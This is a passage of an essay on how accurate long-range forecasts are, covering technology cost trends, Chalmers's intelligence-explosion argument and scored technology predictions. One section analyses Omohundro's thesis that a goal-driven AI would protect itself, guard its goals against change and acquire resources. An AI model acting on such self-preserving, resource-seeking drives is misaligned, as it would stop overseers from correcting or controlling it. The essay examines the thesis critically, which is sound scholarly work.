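When θ is zero, the formula reduces to the simpler one. A θ of 0.63 matched the observed errors. In the example, this value raises the variance from 0.9 to 1.65 and widens the range to between 4% and 49% of today's cost.

| What the forecaster has | One-standard-deviation range after 20 years, as a share of today's cost |
|---|---|
| Exact knowledge of the drift, independent shocks | 7% to 26% |
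| 20 years of data, independent shocks | 5% to 35% |
| 20 years of data, θ = 0.63 | 4% to 49% |
| 5 years of data, independent shocks | 3% to 61% |

(These ranges treat σ as known. Forecasters have to estimate it, which widens the ranges further, considerably so when they have only five years of data.)

The range from 4% to 49% is wide, but it still excludes many outcomes. With autocorrelation included, the technology has only about a 6% chance of being more expensive in 20 years than it is today. The chance that it will be more expensive next year is about 26%. As with Treisman's democracies, the direction of change is easier to forecast over two decades than over one year, because the drift has time to outweigh the shocks.

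Forecasters can use the same method to compare technologies. Suppose a competitor costs a third as much as solar modules and is not getting cheaper. If the cost of solar modules falls by 10% a year, they have an even chance of undercutting the competitor after about 11 years.

### Testing the model

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. These included transistors, DNA sequencing, American milk and Japanese beer. For each technology, they started from every possible past year, used the six most recent years of costs to estimate the drift, and forecast the cost in every later year in the record. This produced 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years.

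Many of those forecasts overlap. Forecasts for 1995 made in 1980 and 1981 will be wrong for much the same reasons, so the 6,391 forecasts are a much weaker test than the same number of independent ones would be. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond used their model to create thousands of artificial data sets with the same structure as the real one, made forecasts from them in the same way, and compared the errors. The real errors looked like the artificial ones when θ was 0.63, but clearly did not when θ was zero.

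A weakness is that Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it made the model's errors match the real ones. Averaging their estimates for individual technologies gave about 0.25, which failed the test. Technologies may therefore be less predictable than the simple model implies for some reason other than autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond suspect that using one θ for every technology is a mistake, but their records were too short to estimate it separately for each. Still, adjusting one number could not have guaranteed a good match at 20 different horizons. The errors also shrank as expected when they used longer records, up to 16 years.

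At the longest horizons, technologies improved slightly more slowly than forecast. Up to 11 years ahead, this bias was small enough to be chance.

The method also partly solves the problem of slow feedback, because the errors in past forecasts for polystyrene and hard drives can be used to estimate the likely error in a 20-year forecast for solar modules. Every technology with a price record adds evidence about how reliable forecasts for the others are.

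A real forecast can now be checked as well. Starting from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt, a 10% annual decline gives a central forecast of about $0.30 for solar modules in 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer give a typical 2023 module cost of $0.26 per watt in 2020 dollars, which is a little lower in 2013 dollars. The forecast was slightly too high but well within its margin of error. This is only one result over ten years, for a technology already known for its steadily falling price.

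### Trends compared with experts

A trend forecast is most useful if it beats the alternative, which is usually expert opinion. Farmer and Lafond point out that expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that experts are often seriously overconfident about technology, with actual values too often falling outside their forecast ranges.

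*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic comparison of these two forecasting methods. In an *expert elicitation*, researchers ask specialists for a range of future values with probabilities attached. Meng and colleagues took elicited cost forecasts for six energy technologies, made their own forecasts with versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, and compared both sets with actual costs in 2019. The models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies.

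The comparison covered at most ten years, the lower limit of a long-range forecast, and CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the researchers warned against concluding that models are better in most cases. For five of the six technologies, costs fell faster than the central forecasts from either trends or experts. Meng and colleagues think that policy and market changes across the energy sector were the likely cause. If so, the six technologies provide fewer than six independent tests, since the same subsidies could have caused errors in the forecasts for all of them.

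Experts may forecast cautiously because they fear ridicule. Gambhir, a researcher, told the news site Quartz that anyone who predicts an 80% fall in cost within ten years risks being ridiculed, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that much in that time. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that recent studies still find many cost projections too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

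Experts can rate a technology's characteristics more reliably than they can forecast its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that uses such ratings. Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much each installation needs customising. They then projected the technology's costs from how quickly costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. When they checked the method against the past costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, between 83% and 100% of the projected range overlapped with actual costs.

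### Survivors, inventions and broken trends

One objection to all this evidence is that it comes from technologies that survived, since a technology has a long price record only if people kept buying it. Farmer and Lafond chose their data mainly by availability, and 39 of the 53 technologies they kept are industrial chemicals and metals. The 13 they dropped included crude oil, which had no significant trend, and nuclear electricity, whose cost in their data had risen by about 14% a year.

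Farmer and Lafond removed half of the 53 technologies at random and found that the results hardly changed. This does not answer the objection, because every random half comes from the same selected group. A better reply is that the method is only for technologies that are already improving, which a forecaster can check before using it. But Farmer and Lafond checked for improvement over the whole record, including the years they were going to forecast. Someone forecasting at the time could not have done so, and would sometimes have trusted a trend that was about to end. The true margins of error are therefore probably somewhat wider than theirs.

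A cost trend can be enough for some purposes even though, as critics can also point out, it does not show what people will invent. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the long exponential trends in computing as a series of overlapping S-curves. Each new technique improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as another takes over. Someone in 1980 could have extended the overall trend without knowing any of the later techniques, by assuming only that engineers would keep finding improvements at about the usual rate.

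The reply works only for technologies that already exist and have a price. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies Wright's law to fusion power plants, but nobody has yet built a commercial one, so users of the standard must assume both the cost of the first plant and the learning rate. Sievert's method could narrow the range of plausible learning rates, but it could not predict whether or when fusion will work. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the breakthrough technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* had picked, judged the picks poor, and suggested monitoring rapid improvement in existing components instead. That would help people notice which technologies are becoming cheap enough to spread, but not foresee one that has no predecessor.

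The last objection is that trends break. *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that the number of components on a chip at first doubled every year and later every two years. Farmer and Lafond accept that breaks occur and left them in their data, so their margins of error allow for breaks of the usual size and frequency. The margins do not allow for a break larger than any in the record, or for one that affects many technologies at once, as seems to have happened in the energy sector. Farmer and Lafond also warn that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over periods of 50 years or less.

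Forecasters can anticipate some breaks in a cost trend by separating the cost into its parts. Baumgärtner and Farmer did this for solar and wind power, using about 20,000 data points from almost 70 countries. The cost of solar modules has fallen by about 12% a year since 1990, and so has the rest of the cost of building a solar plant, such as installation and permits. For wind, the cost of turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, but the other construction costs have not fallen in almost three decades. As turbines become cheaper, these other costs will make up a growing share of the total, so the total must level off. A forecaster who looked only at the overall cost of wind power would see a steady decline and extend it too far.

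A forecast can depend on how the forecaster divides up costs and markets. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen, found that reasonable divisions led to materially different projections, even with the same learning rate. Publishing a forecast at least lets others find out which choices work. Baumgärtner and Farmer predict that wind power will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050, on its way to a floor of about $35, and that solar power will by then be about five times cheaper. They give 50% and 90% ranges for both, so anyone with the 2050 cost data will be able to score the predictions.

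## The case that a field can progress without settled predictions

The claim that machines will set off an intelligence explosion has no date on which people can check it, unlike a forecast of the cost of wind power in a given year. People who take the third position think researchers can still learn about such a claim, because a confirmed prediction is only one kind of knowledge. Sceptics will suspect that this work makes arguments longer rather than better, so each kind of result needs a test.

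### Five kinds of result

Some results separate claims that people had treated as one. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, from a speed explosion, in which faster computers shorten the time needed to design the next ones, so that speed grows hyperbolically. A distinction is useful if one thing can happen without the other and the two need different evidence. This one meets both conditions, because a machine could think a million times faster than a person without having any idea the person could not have had, and faster chips are no evidence that machines can design more intelligent machines.

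Other results are conditionals. Chalmers gives one that does not mention intelligence. Take an ability such as programming, which helps people build machines that can program. Suppose humans can build machines that program better than humans do, and each gain in programming ability brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to build better successors. Then programming ability will grow far beyond the human level unless something intervenes. A conditional is a result if it follows from its stated assumptions and rules something out. "If there is a singularity, history will change" rules out nothing, because a singularity is by definition a break in history.

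Finding a fault in an argument is also progress. Chalmers had argued that if unthinking evolution could produce human intelligence, human engineers should be able to produce it too. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligence may have evolved only a few times in the universe. Anyone able to ask how easily intelligence evolves must live somewhere it did, so its evolution on Earth does not show that the process is easy. One test of a criticism is whether a person who understands it has to change anything. Chalmers did, and in *The Singularity: A Reply* he moved the evolutionary argument to a secondary role.

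Researchers can also show that something is possible given what they know. Chalmers mentions Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machines", a theoretical design for systems that improve themselves while still well below human intelligence. If the design is sound, self-improvement can begin without a human-level mind. The strength of such a result depends on which constraints it takes into account. Nobody had implemented a Gödel machine when Chalmers wrote, and he thought the practical obstacles were large.

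The last kind of result is a hidden assumption. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) identifies one in Lucas's argument that a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence. Lucas had to assume that a program on a real computer behaves like an ideal reasoner, who instantly proves everything its rules allow, rather than like a person, who makes mistakes and copes with contradictions. This assumption is worth exposing because the argument fails without it and informed people could disagree about it.

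### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers's main argument combines several of these kinds of result. Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which has to meet the human-to-mouse standard mentioned earlier. He then argues as follows:

1. People will create AI within centuries.
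2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within further decades.
4. Therefore, superintelligence will exist within centuries, loosely understood.

Each step is conditional on the absence of *defeaters*, which are anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters may be situational, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, or motivational, such as a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers deliberately avoided defining a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, because the argument would then amount to little more than the claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

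Chalmers calls the first premise the *equivalence premise*, and supports it mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, reply that a simulated brain would not understand anything. Chalmers avoids this objection by defining intelligence purely in terms of behaviour, since machines that acted superintelligently would transform the world whether or not they understood anything. A critic can still claim that some non-physical process affects the brain and that nobody can copy it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter settled.

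The second premise, or *extension premise*, depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation has the same problem, since a more exact copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Machine learning is probably extendible, because programmers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Even if the first AI were a simulated brain, Chalmers expects it would help people find an extendible method.

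Chalmers's third premise, the *amplification premise*, is a version of Good's argument. Suppose the first AI+ is δ times as intelligent as its creators, and every machine can build a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself. If δ is 1.1, intelligence reaches 100 times its starting level within 49 generations, because 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. This growth requires what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain instead led to a 5% gain, then a 2.5% gain and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting level.

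Chalmers also lists the ways in which an explosion might fail to happen:

| Obstacle | How it would prevent an explosion | Chalmers's view |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Intelligence has a limit near the human level, humans cannot build anything cleverer than themselves, or each gain leads to a smaller one | Diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious of these |
| Correlation | Machines get better at designing machines but not at other things people care about | An open question |
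| Situational | A disaster or a shortage of resources stops the work | Possible, though energy should last for many generations of machines |
| Motivational | People or machines choose not to build successors, or somebody stops them | The most likely obstacle |

The argument is useful even if nobody confirms a date, because it limits which combinations of beliefs a person can consistently hold. Someone who gives the equivalence premise an 80% chance, the extension premise 90% if there is AI, and the amplification premise 50% if there is AI+ should give superintelligence at least a 36% chance, absent defeaters. A person who thinks 1% is more reasonable has to say which of the other numbers is too high.

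Chalmers's argument does not show that any of its premises is true. In 2010 he gave human-level AI a better than even chance of arriving before 2100, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Either judgement could be wrong without affecting the argument's reasoning.

Defenders of the argument could try to blame any failure on a defeater, but Chalmers's definition would require them to point to a war, a shortage, a ban or a lack of interest. If machines more intelligent than any human had plenty of resources, tried for a century to build far more intelligent successors and failed, the amplification premise would be false.

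### The published replies

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 contributions to a symposium on the argument. In his reply, Chalmers counted about four that wholeheartedly endorsed a singularity, about eleven that were sympathetic, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that were wholeheartedly sceptical. He had wanted to make sceptics say which premise they rejected, but by his account only three of the seven, Selmer Bringsjord, Drew McDermott and Arkady Plotnitsky, engaged with the premises in detail.

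McDermott, an AI researcher, pointed out that a series of improvements reaches a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the last. Chalmers replied that he had stipulated a minimum improvement at every step, so the argument is valid. This answers the formal objection but leaves open whether real machines would improve by that minimum. Chalmers argues that they would, because small differences in human ability lead to large differences in what people design. Alan Turing, for example, helped invent the computer, while an average person invents nothing comparable. But the proportionality thesis requires designing a system more intelligent than its designer, which Turing did not do.

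Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class, so ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers answered that superintelligence need not belong to a more powerful class. A mouse and Einstein may belong to the same class as an ordinary computer, and Bringsjord had not shown that Einstein was near the top of that class.

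Plotnitsky doubted that anyone could simulate something as complex as a brain in time. Chalmers expected scientists to be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections by the end of this century. He allowed a second century for the brain's remaining structure and a third for the body and its surroundings, but admitted that these estimates "are not science". The premise is easier to believe with several centuries allowed for it, but nobody now alive will see it fail.

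Hanson complained instead that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. Average IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade, and he thought that this trend and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers calculated that at this rate scores would rise only 90 points in 300 years, which might make people as intelligent as an AI+ but would leave them far short of an AI++.

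None of the 26 contributions concentrated on the proportionality thesis, although Chalmers thought the argument might largely depend on it. A teacher in one of his audiences had come closer to addressing it, with a parody. If people could train a "superteacher" who was better than any existing teacher at every part of the job, including training teachers, the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this, because a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so anyone who rejects the parody but accepts Good's argument needs to explain why designing machines is different from teaching. Chalmers suggests that the capacity of the human brain limits teaching but might not limit machine design.

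### Taking a prediction apart

Chalmers set out his own premises, but most predictions about AI come without any. Armstrong and colleagues offer a procedure for finding them, which begins by asking what type of claim somebody is making:

- A *timeline or outcome* gives a date for a milestone, such as a machine passing the Turing test by 2000.
- A *scenario* describes what will follow if some condition holds. For example, human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy will cause mass unemployment.
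- A *plan* is a claim that people will reach a goal if they take certain steps, such as creating an AI by scanning a brain and simulating it.
- An *issue or metastatement* is a claim about a whole approach or the whole field, such as that AI is impossible.

By this scheme, Chalmers's equivalence premise is a timeline, his argument from brain simulation is a plan, and his other two premises are scenarios.

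The analyst next identifies the method behind the claim. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish causal models, non-causal models such as Moore's law, and the "outside view", which treats a case as one of a group of similar cases. They also list philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Many predictions combine several methods, and the forecaster's judgement often fills the gaps between them. The analyst then restates the claim so that evidence could count against it, and looks for unstated assumptions.

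Armstrong and colleagues applied this procedure to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro on what he called "AI drives". Omohundro argued that a superintelligent AI built only to play chess well would try to improve itself, protect itself, guard its goal against changes and acquire resources, because all of these would help it win. The researchers classified his claim as a metastatement supported by philosophical argument and expert judgement. It also uses the outside view, since it treats all machines that pursue a goal as members of one group.

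They then divide Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that an AI of ordinary design could develop these drives, and a strong claim, that it very probably would. They consider the weak claim nearly certain, because each step he describes makes the AI better at what its programmers built it to do. The strong claim needs further assumptions.

Omohundro argued that an AI would want to become a consistent maximiser of *expected utility*, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He relied on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which implies that others can exploit anyone whose choices don't fit this pattern. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money. But in practice, people avoid being exploited repeatedly without becoming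 perfectly consistent. An AI might do the same, especially if it had few competitors or thought that changing itself might make it lose some of its values. His argument therefore also assumes that the benefits of consistency outweigh its drawbacks.

Many people don't try to become more rational or powerful, so the strong claim also requires either that most AIs would have different motives from these people or that such people would develop these drives if they became superintelligent. It further requires that AIs' goals be simple enough for general statements about them to be true, and that their drives be strong enough to override everything else.

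This is progress, because people who disagree about the strong claim can now examine its assumptions separately. For example, someone designing an AI could ask whether it will face competitors that exploit small inconsistencies. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest treating Omohundro's agent as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics. Designers could then use it to explain how their own system would differ.

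Their treatment of a related thesis, about the danger of badly programmed AI, is less convincing. They count it as some evidence for the thesis that its authors keep finding flaws in the easy solutions critics propose. These failures do suggest that the next easy solution will fail too, but the thesis's authors are hardly neutral judges of its critics.

### How philosophers progress without agreeing

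Philosophers have worked without decisive tests for much longer than writers on the singularity. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers measures progress by how far experts come to agree on true answers to their field's big questions. He concludes that philosophers have come to agree much less than mathematicians and natural scientists.

In 2009, David Chalmers and David Bourget sent a survey of thirty questions to about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, and about 47% replied. Only one view, that an external world exists and we can know about it, had more than 80% support. On 23 of the questions, no view had as much as 60%. Chalmers also compares the 23 problems that David Hilbert posed in 1900 with those in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved another seven,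 while philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's.

Chalmers attributes the difference partly to method. Mathematicians and scientists can reach surprising conclusions from axioms or observations that nearly everyone accepts. Philosophers nearly always need extra premises, which their opponents can reject without giving up much. Their arguments therefore lead to what he calls "sophisticated disagreement", in which opponents discover what else they must believe to keep their view and replace a crude version of it with a better one.

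Philosophers do agree on smaller matters, particularly negative and conditional claims, such as that knowledge is not simply justified true belief. Someone who checks a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be right has a justified true belief but doesn't know the time. Chalmers thinks philosophers have gained a great deal of collective knowledge of this kind. But *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) reports that they still don't agree on the big questions, even though they publish far more than they used to. It asks whether academic philosophy has become somewhat absurd, with people spending years on narrow papers that hardly anyone reads.

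The comparison supports a modest version of the third position. Writers on the singularity can know which objections fail and which premises matter without knowing whether a singularity will happen. That may satisfy a philosopher, but a government deciding whether to prepare for one also needs to know how likely it is, and agreement on these points does not establish that. However, events could one day settle whether machines can set off an intelligence explosion, while it is hard to imagine an event that would settle whether people have free will.

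### Physical theory ahead of the data

Some physicists claim more, that they can have good reason to trust a theory before anyone has tested it. Their main example is string theory, which aims to describe all the fundamental forces, including gravity, in one framework. In a 2013 book, the philosopher Richard Dawid identified three kinds of argument behind this trust, which *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) and *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) both set out:

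- The *no-alternatives argument*: physicists have looked for another theory that does the same job and have not found one.
- The *unexpected explanation argument*: the theory also explains things that nobody designed it to explain. String theorists point to the entropy of black holes.
- The *meta-inductive argument*: earlier theories in the same tradition won support for similar reasons, and experiments later confirmed them.

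*Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) quotes Dawid and a co-author as requiring at least two of these together. For instance, a failure to find alternatives may show only that few people have looked, so it is stronger evidence in a field where earlier theories without known alternatives tended to succeed.

In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), the physicist Carlo Rovelli denies that non-empirical arguments can confirm a theory. People tend to accumulate arguments for what they already believe, and he thinks scientists learned to avoid this by trusting only empirical evidence. He adds that string theory has alternatives, although its supporters call it the only game in town. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* also describes general relativity and the Standard Model of particle physics as awkward precedents for string theory.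 But Rovelli credits Dawid with analysing how scientists make a *preliminary appraisal* of a theory, which helps them decide what to work on.

Dawid's three arguments support the intelligence explosion hypothesis less than they support string theory. Alternatives such as diminishing returns are easy to describe, and Chalmers describes one himself. The hypothesis was not designed to explain existing observations, so it has had little chance to explain unexpected ones. As for precedents, Chalmers describes the history of AI as a long series of optimistic predictions followed by disappointment. Critics' failure to rule out danger from AI resembles the no-alternatives argument, but that argument gives little support without a good record in the field. Dawid's arguments may therefore help justify research on the hypothesis, but they give little reason to believe it.

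### Conditions that never hold

The third position relies heavily on conditionals, and a critic can ask what anyone learns from a conditional whose condition never holds. In elementary logic, a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. If nobody ever builds an AI+, then "if there is AI+, there will be AI++" and "if there is AI+, there will never be AI++" are both true, so nobody learns anything from the mere fact that either is true.

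People can still learn from the reasons behind an unsettled prediction. An engineer can work out which villages would flood if a dam burst. The dam may never burst, but the calculation is informative because other engineers have tested the same equations on rivers, pipes and other dams. The argument for an intelligence explosion lacks comparable evidence for the proportionality thesis. That evidence would have to come from cases in which better designers built better designers, and teaching, the obvious existing comparison, is not encouraging. But researchers may not have to wait for an AI+. Chalmers points out that a machine well below human intelligence could in principle start the same process if it could design a better successor.

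A conditional claim can also be useful because people prevent its condition. If governments read the argument and banned the development of AI+, nobody would find out whether the amplification premise was true. Governments would not know whether they had avoided a disaster or given up a cure for every known disease.

### Refinement and elaboration

It is also hard to tell conceptual refinement from elaboration, in which writers add terms and qualifications but nobody has to change their beliefs. A reasonable test is whether anyone has to give up a belief or an argument. Chalmers's demotion of his evolutionary argument passes this test. So does the division of Omohundro's thesis into a strong and a weak claim, since anyone who believed the strong claim because of evidence for the weak one now needs other evidence.

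Some of Chalmers's refinements are harder to judge. He accepts that the proportionality thesis may not hold for all machines, and replies that it need hold only for some type of machine, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. Limiting the number of generations makes the claim more precise, but requiring only that some suitable type exists makes it much harder to refute, because a defender can always propose another design when one reaches a limit.

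Armstrong and colleagues found that clarifying a prediction often weakens it. Stating all the assumptions limits the prediction to futures in which they all hold, so it is more likely to be true but rules out less. This is an improvement if the forecaster was overconfident, but taken far enough, it makes the claim uncontroversial and useless.

Testing a prediction drawn from an argument does not always test the argument. In his "Chinese room" paper, Searle used a thought experiment to argue that programs do not understand. Armstrong and colleagues extracted from the paper a prediction that AI based on manipulating labelled symbols would fail, and they judge that prediction correct. But Searle's thought experiment puts no limit on what a machine can do, so it would have been just as strong or weak if symbolic AI had succeeded.

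Good conceptual work may be hard to recognise at the time. In 1955, the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, who included some of the leading experts on computing, proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in machine intelligence in one summer. They had divided the problem into parts and had experience building working systems. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to AI, argued that researchers were underestimating the ambiguity of language and the importance of context. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that by any reasonable standard of the time, the Dartmouth proposal should have been more reliable than Dreyfus's argument, yet the proposal was badly wrong and Dreyfus was largely right. Dreyfus was wrong, however, to suggest that digital computers might be near their limits.

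## How accurate forecasts over ten to thirty years have been

Most long-range technology forecasts predict the year by which a technology such as a robot scout or satellite television will exist, rather than its cost. A few researchers have graded old forecasts of this kind and found success rates from 14% to 76%. Much of the difference comes from how they graded.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

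In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected works of professional futurism. The book lists a hundred technical innovations that they thought "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Richard Albright asked eight experts from industry and academia to grade the list, and published the results in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002).

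The experts independently graded each forecast on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 something that had not happened yet but might, a 4 a wrong forecast, and a 5 a forecast that left the expert wondering what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred met that standard. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) lists business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to people's homes among the best forecasts, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives among the worst.

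Averaging the grades can give odd results. A forecast passed if four experts gave it a 1 and the other four gave it a 3, although half the panel thought it had not happened. A forecast failed if seven experts gave it a 2 and one gave it a 3, although those seven thought it had happened. Muehlhauser points out that, strictly, grades of this kind should not be averaged, but he doubts that this changed the overall result much.

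About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. The hundred forecasts averaged only about eleven per field, so judging two of them differently could change a field's score by almost twenty percentage points. That is too small to explain computing's lead, which later studies also found.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95% of the innovations to happen. He bases this partly on a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they suggested even odds, give or take a factor of five (a probability between 17% and 83%), so they must have given the first hundred more than 83%. If a hundred forecasts are each given 90% and 45 come true, the Brier score is 0.45 × 0.01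 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

Kahn and Wiener also said they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, so Muehlhauser admits he may have misread them. He considers it hard to tell whether 45% is a good result, because there is no baseline. Nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely the same hundred innovations were.

### Why one study found 14% and another 76%

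Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful if the event happened and the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A twenty-year forecast could therefore be up to six years early or late, and a five-year forecast up to a year and a half. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more did, even though the longer forecasts had wider margins.

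These percentages appear in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), which also reports a new study with a much better result. Kott and Perconti collected forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, using five sources that included a magazine article, a think-tank report and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements, such as the prediction that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout.

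Ten senior US Army scientists then graded the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four grading each statement. When the graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti usually went with the prevailing view, but gave extra weight to those who knew the field best. A technology counted as available if anyone in a technologically developed country had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or used it, even experimentally. The average grade was 0.76. Kott and Perconti published in 2018, before the deadline, so some of the statements graded as failures may still have come true in time.

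Kott and Perconti also describe a rare thirty-year test by Parente and Anderson-Parente. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine of 18 scenarios for mental health care would happen and the other nine would not. By 2011, they had been right about 13 of the 18, or 72%. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty. With so few forecasts, the result is compatible with a true success rate from about 47% to 90%.

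| Who graded the forecasts | Subject | Years ahead | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright's panel | 100 innovations | 33 | An average grade of "good prediction" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technology forecasts | 11 or more | The event happened within 30% of the forecast's length | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | About 20–30 | The technology existed, with partial credit | 76% |
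| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 mental health scenarios | 30 | The yes-or-no prediction was right | 72% |

The 14% and the 76% are compatible because the two studies define success differently. Suppose someone predicted in 1990 that a weapon would appear in 2020, and it appeared in 1995. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success because the weapon existed by 2020, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because their margin for this thirty-year forecast would begin in 2011. The 14% is also weak evidence about forecasts thirty years ahead, because Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers.

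Counting a forecast as correct if the technology existed by the predicted year, rather than only if it arrived within the margin, could raise the success rate from 14% to about 50%. This rough estimate relies on Fye and colleagues' finding that events were as likely to happen earlier than predicted as later. If 14 of a hundred events fell within the margin and the other 86 were evenly divided, 43 happened too early. About seven more fell within the margin but before the predicted year, so about 50 of the hundred technologies existed by that year. The number would be lower if some of the events never happened. Something other than the timing rule must explain the rest of the gap.

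Partial credit explains little of the success rate. Of Kott and Perconti's 81 statements, 71 had a final grade of either 0 or 1, and if only grades above a half count as correct, the success rate is still 73%. The choice of statements may matter more, because Kott and Perconti left out those that were too vague to grade, such as a "growing role of information", and those about nuclear weapons, naval and air operations or secret technologies.

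They also removed the forecasters' caveats, which probably made the grading harsher. A statement that a technology might be available if research went well became a statement that it would be. In *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, Poast gives an example of a forecast whose condition people ignored. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability if NATO dissolved. Critics count this as a failed prediction, while it seems quite accurate to Poast. But NATO expanded instead of dissolving, so nobody can score the forecast.

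Some of the military forecasts were easy. In 1991, one forecaster predicted that drones would be used for reconnaissance, although American forces had already used them that way in that year's Gulf War. Another predicted that computers would be common on the battlefield. Without a baseline, nobody can say how many of the 81 statements an ordinary officer would have got right in 1995.

Kott and Perconti also did not count the important technologies that appeared by 2020 without anyone forecasting them, so a forecaster who published only one safe prediction could score 100% while missing all of them. They consider missing an important technology as serious as making a false prediction, because a country could be surprised by a weapon it never thought to prepare for.

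By their third, more generous measure, 72 of the 81 statements (89%) named a direction in which researchers had made significant advances and were still investing. This is a weak test of a forecast, because a 1960 prediction that commercial fusion power would arrive by 1980 would pass it. Researchers have made progress on fusion, and governments still fund the work.

### Information and machinery

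The clearest pattern in these studies is that forecasts about information technology are more accurate than forecasts about physical technology. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about sensors, communication, command systems and cyber warfare received an average grade of 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. They calculated that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time, or about 3.5% of the time if a grade of exactly 0.5 counts as a failure.

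The lowest average, 0.50, was for weapons fired at visible targets, partly because the forecasters contradicted one another. One predicted that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aircraft, and another that no such guns would be available on the ground or in the air. Two of the statements about lasers also conflict. At most one statement in each pair could be true, so this group of nine could not have averaged more than about 0.78. These contradictions lowered the average for all 43 physical statements by at most about 0.05, much less than the gap of 0.22.

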